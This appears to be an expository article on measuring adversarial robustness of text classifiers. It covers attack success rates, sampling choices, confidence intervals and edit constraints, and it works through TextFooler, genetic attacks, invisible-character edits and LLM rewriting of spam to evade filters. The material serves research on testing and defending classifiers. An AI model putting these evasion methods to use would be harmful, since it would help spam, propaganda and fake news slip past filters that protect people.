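# Baselines and test conditions in adversarial robustness tests of text classifiers

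## Text classifiers, attacks and the attack success rate

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, file news stories by topic, or flag abusive comments. An adversarial robustness test measures how a classifier, called the victim model, performs when someone edits its inputs to make it err. The tester takes texts whose correct labels are known, runs one or more attacks (automatic procedures that edit the texts), and reports the attack success rate, which is how often the prediction becomes wrong.

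The attack success rate depends not only on the classifier but also on which texts the tester picks, which edits the attack may make, and how much effort it may use. Whether a rate counts as high depends on the baseline attacks, which are the existing or simple attacks against which researchers judge a new attack or a model's robustness.

### Two kinds of classifier

Many tests attack a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The best known is BERT, which Google trained on a large body of unlabelled text and released in 2018. To fine-tune it as a classifier, developers add a small output layer that gives each label a score, then continue the training on labelled examples of the task. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) trained a version with 110 million parameters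 on about 9,000 sentences from film reviews, and it labelled 85.8% of the test sentences correctly.

Models built to write text can be converted into classifiers in the same way. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a classification layer and fine-tuned the models on 20,000 examples per task. Even their smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, correctly classified 98% of emails as spam or not spam and 86% of film reviews as positive or negative.

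A general language model can also classify text without being trained for the task. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the user sends a model such as GPT-4o an instruction together with the text. The model answers in ordinary words, and a program maps the answer to a label. For a spam filter, the instruction would be to say whether the message is spam. Because the instruction is part of the classifier, a test of a prompted model evaluates one model with one prompt.

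Encoders are still useful alongside prompted models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that fine-tuned BERT-family models matched and often beat prompted ones, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. For *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) downloaded 33 public SMS spam filters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and got 11 to run, several of them relatives of BERT. The best of the 11 labelled 95% of 10,000 messages correctly.

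### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The idea became familiar through image classifiers. A digital image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every number by an amount too small for the eye to notice. The picture looks the same and should get the same label, but the classifier gives it a different one.

The smallest possible change to a text replaces, adds or removes one character, and a reader can see the difference. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) state in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. A small edit can also change the meaning greatly. In one of their examples, changing a single word turns Shakespeare's "summer's day" into a "winter's day".

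Their answer was to define an adversarial example in text by rules. The edited text must make the prediction wrong and satisfy four groups of constraints: the meaning stays the same, the grammar stays sound, the characters overlap enough with the original, and a reader does not suspect tampering. Which of these matter depends on the use. Someone trying to slip a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, while a spammer can probably tolerate a typo. An edit to a text may also change its correct label, so somebody has to check the label. Testers of image classifiers mostly avoid this problem, because an imperceptible change of pixels leaves the correct label the same.

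Edits that leave the text on the screen unchanged are a partial exception. Computers store characters as numeric codes, and some codes display nothing or display a letter that looks just like another. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) built attacks from such edits. One edit significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three were enough to break most models. The edits are invisible only to people, and Boucher and colleagues recommend that text systems clean their inputs, as other software does. The edits also have to reach the victim. When Salman and colleagues sent samples between real phones, invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but codes that reverse the order of display did not.

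### The four parts of an attack

Until 2020 most attacks came with their own code, their own data and their own victim models, which made them hard to compare. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, offered a common description along with a free software library of the same name. In their scheme every attack has four parts:

- The goal function determines, from the victim model's output, whether the attack has succeeded.
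- The constraints are the rules that an edited text must satisfy.
- The transformation generates candidate edits, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym.
- The search method picks which candidates to try on the victim model, and in what order.

Their example is a five-word film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier labels positive with 99% confidence. The attack is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues had published the year before. Its goal function is met when the classifier gives any label other than the correct one. Its transformation looks up each word in a table of word vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that synonyms lie close together, and returns up to 50 near neighbours. The constraints then rule out most unsuitable edits. Function words such as "by" and "the" cannot be replaced, a replacement must be the same part of speech as the original,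 and the edited sentence must stay above a minimum similarity to the previous version, as scored by a separate neural network.

That leaves "perfect", "performance" and "actor" to work on, and the search method has to choose where to begin. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score of the correct label falls:

*I*(*w*) = *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* without *w*)

Here *X* is the review, *F* is the victim model's score for the correct label, and *I*(*w*) is the importance of the word *w*. If the deletion alone changes the prediction, the formula adds the rise in the new label's score. The search starts with the most important word and tries the replacements that satisfy the constraints. If any of them changes the prediction, the search takes the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers *F* most and moves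 on to the next word. In this case one swap was enough to make the classifier label "Spotless performance by the actor" negative, with 100% confidence.

The transformation and the constraints define the search space, which is the set of all edited texts that the attack could in principle produce from one input. This space grows quickly with the number of editable words. Three words with ten permitted replacements each give 1,330 edited texts, and ten such words give about 26 billion. No practical search tries them all, so a failed attack shows only that this search found no successful edit in this space. A better search might have succeeded on the same text.

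Morris and colleagues packaged published attacks as "attack recipes", each a fixed combination of the four parts. The library had 16 in 2020, and the current documentation of TextAttack lists 24. Three of the older ones look like this:

| Recipe | Goal function | Constraints | Transformation | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Word-vector distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Synonym swap from word vectors | Greedy, most important word first |
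| Alzantot | Any wrong label | Word-vector distance, share of words changed, fluency under a language model | Synonym swap from word vectors | Genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects edited texts |
| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Number of character edits | Inserting, deleting, swapping or substituting characters | Greedy, most important word first |

TextFooler and the Alzantot recipe use the same transformation but different constraints and search methods, so a gap between their success rates has at least two possible causes. The documentation advises against comparing recipes as packaged.

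Researchers can also replace TextAttack's components. For their SMS tests, Salman and colleagues added their own constraints. The attacks could change only the 500 most frequent keywords in the spam messages, by at most one character each, and had to leave links, email addresses and phone numbers intact. The last rule makes sense because scammers can't profit from a broken link.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

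An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. With two labels there is no difference, because a misclassified spam message can only be labelled "not spam". With four news topics, an untargeted attack on a sports story succeeds if the label changes to world news, business or science, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label, such as business. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so for the same search space the best possible targeted success rate cannot exceed the best possible untargeted rate.

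An attack's success rate can depend on which label it starts from, even when there are only two. Jin and colleagues found it easy to edit a real news article until the classifier labeled it fake, but much harder to get a fake article labeled real. A single rate over both kinds of article combines the two, though only the second kind of attack would interest someone spreading fake news.

An attacker can have three main levels of access to the victim model. At the highest level, which researchers call white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals and so compute its gradients, which measure how the model's error would respond to a small change at each point of the input. The gradients indicate almost directly which words are worth changing. Howe and colleagues could use a white-box attack because they had the weights of every model they tested. Researchers call any lower level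 of access black-box.

With access to scores, the attacker sends texts and gets back the label and a confidence figure. TextFooler works at this level, since its importance formula needs nothing else. The formula isn't useful with labels only, because the attacker can see whether deleting "perfect" changes the label but not whether it came close. Label-only attacks therefore tend to replace words at random until the label changes, then work back towards the original while keeping the label wrong, as Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *LBA*. They gave all five label-only attacks in their comparison the same random start, so the five have the same success rate in each test and differ in how much of the text they changed.

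Label-only access is probably closest to what an outside attacker has. Guo and colleagues write that most real services return no confidence scores, and Sultana and colleagues say the same of modern language models. The commercial spam services that Salman and colleagues tested offer label-only access or something close to it. One returns only "spam" or "ham", and another returns a whole number from 0 to 6. Attacks can still succeed with only labels. Sultana and colleagues had a language model rewrite spam messages over at most eight rounds of feedback, using only the victim model's predicted labels. The attack succeeded on 52% of the SMS spam that GPT-4o had at first labelled correctly.

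### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and after-attack accuracy

Three percentages summarise a test, and an invented case shows how they fit together. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 film reviews correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of unedited inputs that it gets right, is 90%. The attack then goes to work on those 90 reviews and finds an accepted edit that makes the prediction wrong for 72 of them. The attack success rate is 72 out of 90, or 80%. Once every successful edit is in place, the classifier is still right on 18 of the original 100 reviews, so its after-attack accuracy is 18%. The three are tied together:

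after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

or, here, 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

The equation holds only if the denominator of the success rate is the number of inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack, and not every paper uses that denominator. Howe and colleagues justify it by explaining that when the model already gets a text wrong, an error after the attack may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness.

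The same conversion works for published figures. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a loss of 74.5 points. Dividing that loss by the original 86.0 gives a success rate of about 87%.

The attack success rate and the after-attack accuracy mean little without the clean accuracy. If half of the 100 reviews are positive, a classifier that labels every review positive has a clean accuracy of 50%. No edit can change its output, so its attack success rate is 0% and its after-attack accuracy is also 50%. This useless classifier therefore scores better on both robustness measures than the useful one, whose after-attack accuracy is 18%.

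Researchers use these figures to compare attacks on the same model, to compare models under the same attack, and to judge defences. A common defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. When Morris and colleagues trained a small neural network of an older type against TextFooler, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2% to 30%, while its clean accuracy fell from 77% to 62%.

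## Which inputs are attacked, and how many

Before running an attack, the tester decides which classes to attack, how long the texts should be, how to sample them from the test set, how many to sample, and whether to keep texts that the victim model already misclassifies. These decisions can change the reported success rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same classifier and the same attack.

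### Texts that the model already gets wrong

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 texts, the victim model labels 850 of them correctly, and the attack flips the prediction on 340 of those 850. Testers usually skip the 150 texts the model had already mislabeled, because there is no correct prediction to flip. Papers differ on whether those 150 still count in the total.

Dividing by the 850 correctly labelled texts gives a success rate of 40%. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate this way, as does *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a paper on classifiers in general.

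Dividing by all 1,000 texts gives 34%. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) prints a formula of this kind. It divides the number of texts classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it by the size of the whole test set. A few pages later, the paper defines the rate over correctly classified texts only, and its results follow the second definition.

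A third figure counts every wrong prediction after the attack, which gives 150 + 340 = 490 texts, or 49%. This is one reading of the definition that Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) give in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*: the "ratio of number of wrong predictions to the total number of adversarial examples". The ratio depends on which texts count as adversarial examples. It is 49% if every one of the 1,000 inputs has an adversarial version, and 40% if only the 850 attacked inputs do. If an adversarial example is defined as a text that fools the model, as in the same paper's list of terms, the ratio is always 100%.

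The remaining 510 texts give an after-attack accuracy of 51%. Wang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both report this figure, which is the least ambiguous of the four.

A paper's accuracy figures can show which definition of success rate it used. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the character-editing attack DeepWordBug cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.2% to 15.3%, and they report a success rate of 82.3%. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy, (86.2 − 15.3) / 86.2, gives the same figure, whereas counting every wrong prediction would give 84.7%. So they divided by the number of inputs BERT originally classified correctly, whatever their wording suggests. Jin and colleagues describe their rate in nearly the same words, and their numbers fit the same calculation.

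With *a* for clean accuracy and *s* for the success rate on correctly labelled inputs, the conversions are:

share of all inputs flipped = *a* × *s*

share of all inputs wrong after the attack = 1 − *a* × (1 − *s*)

When clean accuracy is close to 100%, all three rates nearly agree, so the choice of denominator hardly matters. The rates differ more as clean accuracy falls, and Gidatkar and colleagues report an extreme case. They ran TextFooler on BERT with 100 short film-review texts. BERT labelled only 48 correctly, and the attack flipped 45 of those. They also ran BERT-Attack, which uses a BERT model to suggest replacement words, on RoBERTa, a similar model to BERT that was pre-trained for longer. RoBERTa labelled 7 of 20 texts correctly, and the attack flipped none.

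| Definition | Invented case | BERT under TextFooler | RoBERTa under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, out of correctly labelled inputs | 40% | 94% | 0% |
| Flipped, out of all inputs | 34% | 45% | 0% |
| Wrong after the attack, out of all inputs | 49% | 97% | 65% |
| After-attack accuracy | 51% | 3% | 35% |

The BERT result could be reported as either 94% or 45%. Under the third definition, an attack that never succeeded against RoBERTa would have a success rate of 65%.

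These conversions require the clean accuracy on the attacked sample, which may differ from the accuracy on the full test set. Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 texts at random per dataset. For short film reviews, the two accuracies are almost the same, at 85.8% on the standard test set and 86.0% on the attacked sample. For fake news, BERT's accuracy was 99.9% on a test set of about 2,000 articles and 97.8% on the attacked sample. These figures imply two or three errors in the whole test set but 22 in half of it. Random sampling can't produce that, so something about the texts or the model must have differed between the two measurements.

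One other way of counting produces rates that can't be converted. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) ran one set of tests on every input, including those the model had misclassified, and counted any change of prediction as a success. Suppose the attack in the invented case also changed the label on 120 of the 150 misclassified texts. The rate would then be 460 out of 1,000, or 46%, but with only two labels, those 120 changes would have corrected the model's mistakes.

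### Which class

Przybyła and colleagues ran a second set of tests that is closer to what a real attacker wants. They kept only the non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly detected, and tried to make them pass as credible. The results for a fine-tuned BERT on the four tasks of their benchmark, BODEGA, show how much this selection matters. The rates are the share of inputs on which the attack changed the prediction.

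| Task | TextFooler, all inputs | TextFooler, detected non-credible only | DeepWordBug, all inputs | DeepWordBug, detected non-credible only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly partisan news articles | 92% | 85% | 29% | 20% |
| Sentences with propaganda techniques | 77% | 77% | 36% | 64% |
| Claims checked against evidence | 70% | 49% | 53% | 27% |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 41% | 70% | 23% | 56% |

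The rumour detector looks the most robust of the four classifiers when TextFooler is run on all inputs. On only the texts that an attacker would care about, its predictions are flipped 70% of the time, and the fact checker is the most robust. Both columns are correct, but it would be wrong to compare a rate from one with a rate from the other.

The selection drops both the misclassified texts and a whole class, and the published rates do not separate the two effects. The effect of dropping a class may depend on how balanced the data is. Non-credible texts make up about half of the data for partisan news and fact checking, where the rates fell, but only about 30% for propaganda and rumours, where the rates rose or stayed the same. A classifier trained mostly on ordinary texts may favour the ordinary label, which would make it easy to push a text towards that label. This explanation is a guess,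 and it doesn't hold everywhere. On a version of Google's Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, restricting the partisan-news test raised TextFooler's rate from 70% to 89%.

A rate over both classes is an average of the two class rates, weighted by each class's share of the sample, so it depends on the mix of classes. If an attack flips 90% of one class and 20% of the other, a balanced sample gives 55%, while a sample with one text of the first class for every four of the second gives 34%. Jin and colleagues found a large gap of this kind, with real news much easier to flip than fake news. Reporting each class separately avoids the problem. So does attacking only the class that matters, as one test from 2025 did with spam, hateful, toxic and false texts.

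### How long the texts are, and how sure the model is

The effect of length depends on the attack. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 87% on film reviews averaging 20 words and 85% on reviews averaging 215 words. TextFooler reached these similar rates with no limit on queries to the model, and it used an average of 1,134 queries per long review, compared with 166 per short one.

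Liu and colleagues ran TextFooler against their own BERT classifiers on the same two collections of reviews, with a limit of 100 queries per text. The success rate was 47.1% on the short reviews and 7.1% on the long ones. TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words by importance, so on a typical long review it reaches the limit before replacing anything. Liu and colleagues' own attack prepares its edited texts on other models and tries only ten of them on the victim model. Its success rate was higher on long reviews (99.1%) than on short ones (70.2%), probably because a long text has more words to replace.

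A tester who used only long texts would conclude that BERT is very robust or completely defenceless, depending on the attack. The effect of length is also hard to separate from that of the kind of text. In the BODEGA results, news articles and Twitter threads are both long, but TextFooler changed the prediction on 92% of the articles and 41% of the threads.

The effect of selecting texts by the model's confidence is harder to judge. Texts the model is unsure about seem likely to be the easiest to attack, because their scores have the least distance to move. If so, keeping only confident predictions would lower the success rate. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well confidence identifies the easy texts. They measured a text's attackability by the smallest change, on the attack's own measure of distance, that changes the prediction.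 They then tried to predict this for a held-out model, using two collections of short texts.

Confidence was a poor predictor of which texts were easy to attack. A small neural network trained on the internal representations of three other models did much better, but it did not carry over to other attacks because which texts were easy depended on the attack. Filtering texts by confidence will therefore change the success rate, but the confidence scores alone are not enough to calculate by how much.

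For example, one classifier that Przybyła and colleagues attacked, a small recurrent network, labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. After 26 attempts, the attack changed "Despite" to "Given", and the classifier labelled the sentence "no propaganda" with 55% confidence.

### How sure a single rate can be

An attack's success rate on a sample of texts is an estimate of its success rate on all texts of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval indicates how far off the estimate may be. If testers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

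The usual 95% confidence interval for an attack's success rate is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate on *n* attacked texts. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. It works badly for small samples and breaks down when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on 7 texts out of 7, for example, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated test results with known true rates. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

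They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no results. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When every attack succeeds, the upper end of the interval is 100% and the lower end simplifies to *n* / (*n* + *z*²). For 7 out of 7, the lower end is 7 / 10.84, or 65%. By symmetry, the interval for 0 out of 7 is 0% to 35%.

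### A test with seven attacked texts

These numbers are needed to interpret the main result of Gidatkar and colleagues. In their summary table, BERT-Attack has a success rate of 100% on BERT and 0% on RoBERTa, and TextFooler has a success rate of 0% on Flan-T5 (a Google model trained to follow instructions). They call RoBERTa's score perfect and say it indicates complete resilience.

These rates come from very small samples, except for the run of TextFooler on BERT, which used 100 texts. For RoBERTa, a separate table lists 7 failed attacks and 13 skipped texts, or 20 texts in total. For BERT, 7 successes at a clean accuracy of 35% also imply 20 texts, and Flan-T5's clean accuracy of 35% fits the same number. The summary table gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20%, but the separate table gives it as 35%. If 20% is right and the sample was again 20 texts, the attack was tried on only four.

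| Test | Successes | Reported rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on BERT | 45 of 48 | 94% | 83% to 98% |
| BERT-Attack on BERT | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% to 100% |
| TextFooler on Flan-T5 | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 35% |
| BERT-Attack on RoBERTa | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 35% |
| The same, if clean accuracy was 20% | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 49% |

The intervals for BERT do not overlap with the others, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Seven failed attacks do not show complete resilience, however, because an attack that succeeds on one text in three could also fail seven times in a row.

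Clean accuracy is a bigger problem than sample size. The film-review dataset has two labels, so guessing would get about half the texts right, but BERT got 48% in one run and 35% in the other, and Flan-T5 got 35%. Neither was a working sentiment classifier. Wang and colleagues' BERT model scored 92.6% on the same dataset after ordinary fine-tuning. Flan-T5 and RoBERTa may have scored 0% because they gave nearly every text the same label, and the published figures are not enough to rule that out. The methods section also assigns RoBERTa to a question-answering dataset, so its 0% may not come from the same task as BERT's 100%.

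BERT-Attack does work on properly trained RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues reported a 73.5% success rate on film reviews, more than twice the upper end of the interval for 0 out of 7. The models in both papers are old, but the comparison is still a good reason to check clean accuracy before believing a success rate of zero.

### Why samples are small

Robustness tests attack few texts mainly because attacks take so much computation. An ordinary accuracy test needs one prediction per text, while an attack may need thousands. In the BODEGA tests, a genetic algorithm used an average of 4,425 queries per Twitter thread against BERT. With 415 threads, that is about 1.8 million predictions for one attack on one model in one task, and Przybyła and colleagues ran 256 such combinations. They limited each task to about 400 texts so that they could include slow attacks.

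Tests of commercial and very large models can be more limited. Liu and colleagues used 500 texts per dataset for models on their own machines but only 100 for the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, which limit the number of queries. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which attacks the confidence that models express in words, tries only some of its attacks on its largest models, citing their high cost.

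This is reasonable as long as the reader can see how much precision is lost. For an observed success rate of 50%, the Wilson interval runs from 30% to 70% with 20 attacked texts, from 40% to 60% with 100, from 45% to 55% with 400 and from 47% to 53% with 1,000. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many texts. A hundred texts are enough to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 80%, but too few to estimate a rate to within five points. The width depends on how many texts are attacked after the tester has dropped misclassified inputs and unwanted classes. If only rumours are attacked and they make up a third of a sample of 415 threads, about 136 threads remain, and fewer once the tester drops the undetected rumours.

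In the Alibaba test, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 64.1% for their own attack and 59.8% for the best competitor. Those percentages fit 59 and 55 successes out of 92 correctly labelled reviews, a lead of four. The confidence interval for 59 out of 92 runs from 54% to 73%, and the competitor's rate is well inside it. Deciding whether one attack beats the other takes a paired test of the difference, because both attacked the same reviews. On Google's service, the same attack reached 75.3% against 37.1%, and a sample of 100 was large enough to detect the difference.

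All these intervals assume that the tester drew the texts independently. Bowyer and colleagues warn that results on related items, such as several questions about one passage, tend to be correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent results. Attack samples often contain related texts. Przybyła and colleagues took every thread in their rumour test from a single event, the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and trained the classifier on other events. This is a realistic test, because a rumour detector will always face new events. But the 415 threads share names, places and phrases, and an interval computed from them accounts for variation between threads about this event, not for variation between events.

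## Which edits the attack may make

Once the tester has chosen the texts, the constraints decide which edits of those texts can count as successes. Morris and colleagues write the rule as a set of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold:

success = *G*(*F*, *x*′) and *C*₁(*x*, *x*′) and *C*₂(*x*, *x*′) and so on

Here *x* is the original text, *x*′ the edited one and *F* the victim model. *G* is true when the prediction is wrong, and each *C* is true when the edit satisfies one constraint. If an edit fools the model but breaks a constraint, the attack discards it and keeps searching. If it finds no other edit that works, the tester records a failure. Constraints can therefore affect the success rate more than the attack itself does. On one set of short film reviews, changing only the constraints moved TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 91% to 11%.

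### How the constraints work

Raina and Gales divide constraints into pre-transformation constraints, which restrict where the attack may edit, and distance constraints, which limit how much the edited text may differ from the original.

TextFooler has several rules that limit which edits it may make. The version in TextAttack never changes the same word twice. Its list of protected function words includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't remove an ordinary negation, but the list omits "hardly". In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a negative review, and BERT switched its label to positive. TextFooler also has a part-of-speech rule, but it lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

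Distance constraints need a number. For single words, most attacks use the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual table of vectors is "counter-fitted", meaning that its makers pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart. Other attacks limit the distance *d* between the vectors instead. For vectors of length one, the two measures are equivalent:

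*d*² = 2 − 2 cos θ

The genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018 allows a squared distance of at most 0.5 between a word and its replacement, which is equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. TextFooler's threshold is also 0.5, but it applies to cosine similarity, so TextFooler allows replacements that are much less similar to the original words.

Attacks also measure sentence similarity by comparing vectors. A separate neural network, the sentence encoder, produces a vector for each version of the text. Many attacks encode only a window of words around the latest edit. To check grammar, an attack can run a proofreading program such as LanguageTool and reject any edit that adds an error.

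Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It suits attacks that misspell words, but it does not measure meaning. For example, "now worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" differ by only one character.

The simplest limit is the share of words changed. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counted an attack as successful only if it changed fewer than 25% of the words, and allowed four synonyms per word. It measured sentence similarity and grammar only afterwards. In a 20-word review, this rule allows up to four changed words, which gives about 1.3 million possible edited texts if every word has four synonyms. With 50 candidates per word, as in TextFooler, it would allow about 30 billion.

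Published attacks differ in almost all of these settings. The values below come mostly from a list in Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*

| Attack | Replacement words | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Other constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | 8 nearest word vectors | 0.75 | None | Fluency, share of words changed |
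| PWWS (2019) | Synonyms from the WordNet dictionary | None | None | None |
| TextFooler (2019) | 50 nearest word vectors | 0.5 | 0.878 | Part of speech |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | 48 suggestions from BERT | None | At most 0.7, depending on the dataset | Share of words changed |
| BAE (2020) | Suggestions from BERT | None | 0.936 | None |
| TFAdjusted (2020) | 50 nearest word vectors | 0.9 | 0.98 | Part of speech, no new grammar errors |
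| A2T (2021) | 20 nearest word vectors, or BERT | 0.8 | 0.9 | Part of speech |

The sentence thresholds are not all on one scale, because TFAdjusted and A2T use different encoders from the others.

### Thresholds from human ratings

TFAdjusted came out of Morris and colleagues' study of the quality of the edits that TextFooler and the genetic attack accepted. They judged the edits against three of their four kinds of constraint: meaning, grammar and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They left out the fourth, overlap with the original, because a program can measure it easily. These requirements depend on the setting. An edit that keeps the meaning usually keeps the correct label, but if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label. A sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework might look suspicious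 in an academic paper.

For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful edits and asked ten online workers per edit whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Workers answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the required average was 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, even though the genetic attack had a stricter word threshold. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler benefited from its sentence check, but the attacks had also been run on different models, TextFooler on BERT and the genetic attack on an older recurrent network.

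These ratings look very different from those Jin and colleagues had published for TextFooler. Jin and colleagues had two judges per text mark each edited review as similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar, and the average was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the question the judges were asked. Two texts that share most of their words look "similar" even if one changed word reverses the meaning, so Morris and colleagues highlighted the changes and asked their judges about those.

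The edits did poorly on the other criteria too. LanguageTool found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors people seldom make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Workers shown a mix of real and edited short reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues then set new thresholds from human judgement. They asked workers whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, plotted the answers against word similarity, and chose a word-similarity threshold of 0.9. Keeping that fixed, they generated edits at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 edits at each. They chose 0.98, where workers agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. TFAdjusted is TextFooler with these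 two thresholds and a grammar check. Its search method is unchanged.

Its edits scored 4.06 on long film reviews, 4.18 on short ones and 3.94 on Yelp reviews of businesses, which was still just short of the target. Workers' accuracy at spotting edited reviews dropped to 58.8%.

### Success rates under the stricter constraints

The success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The table gives these rates for BERT as a share of the inputs the model had labelled correctly. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the model has to label whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The last three columns show the results when Morris and colleagues removed one constraint from TFAdjusted and kept the rest.

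| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without word similarity | Without sentence similarity | Without grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

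The word similarity constraint matters most. Without it, the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs in every dataset, even with the strict sentence threshold in place. Removing the sentence threshold has a smaller but large effect, and removing the grammar check has almost none. The comparison for MultiNLI is slightly inexact because the ablation gives TFAdjusted's own rate as 14.3%.

The strict constraints also leave fewer adversarial examples for training. From 9,595 short reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's examples raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

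### Is TextFooler better than the genetic attack?

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as stronger than the genetic attack, comparing their own results with its published ones. TextFooler scored 99.7% against 97.0% on long film reviews, and 95.8% against 70.0% on SNLI. But it also uses a different search method and looser constraints, and either could explain its lead.

Morris and colleagues separated the two by running both search methods against BERT under the same constraints, on 1,000 short film reviews.

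| Constraints | TextFooler's greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1%, with 77 queries per text | 95.0%, with 3,226 queries per text |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6%, with 27 queries per text | 12.0%, with 4,432 queries per text |

With equal constraints, the genetic search finds more successful edits than TextFooler's search, so TextFooler's earlier lead came from its looser constraints. The genetic search uses over 40 times as many queries under the loose constraints and over 160 times as many under the strict ones. Its lead under the strict constraints is no more than 14 reviews, and the two rates alone aren't enough to tell whether that is more than chance. Its lead of 3.9 points under the loose constraints is more convincing. Changing the search method moves the rate by a few points, while changing the constraints moves it by about 80.

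Yu and colleagues report a 65.6% success rate for the genetic attack on BERT with short film reviews. They allowed four synonyms per word, changes to under 25% of the words and 2,000 queries per text. That query limit is below the genetic search's average in either row of the table, so the edit constraints are not the only reason the results differ. Published success rates for this attack on BERT now include 12%, 66% and 95% on the same collection of reviews.

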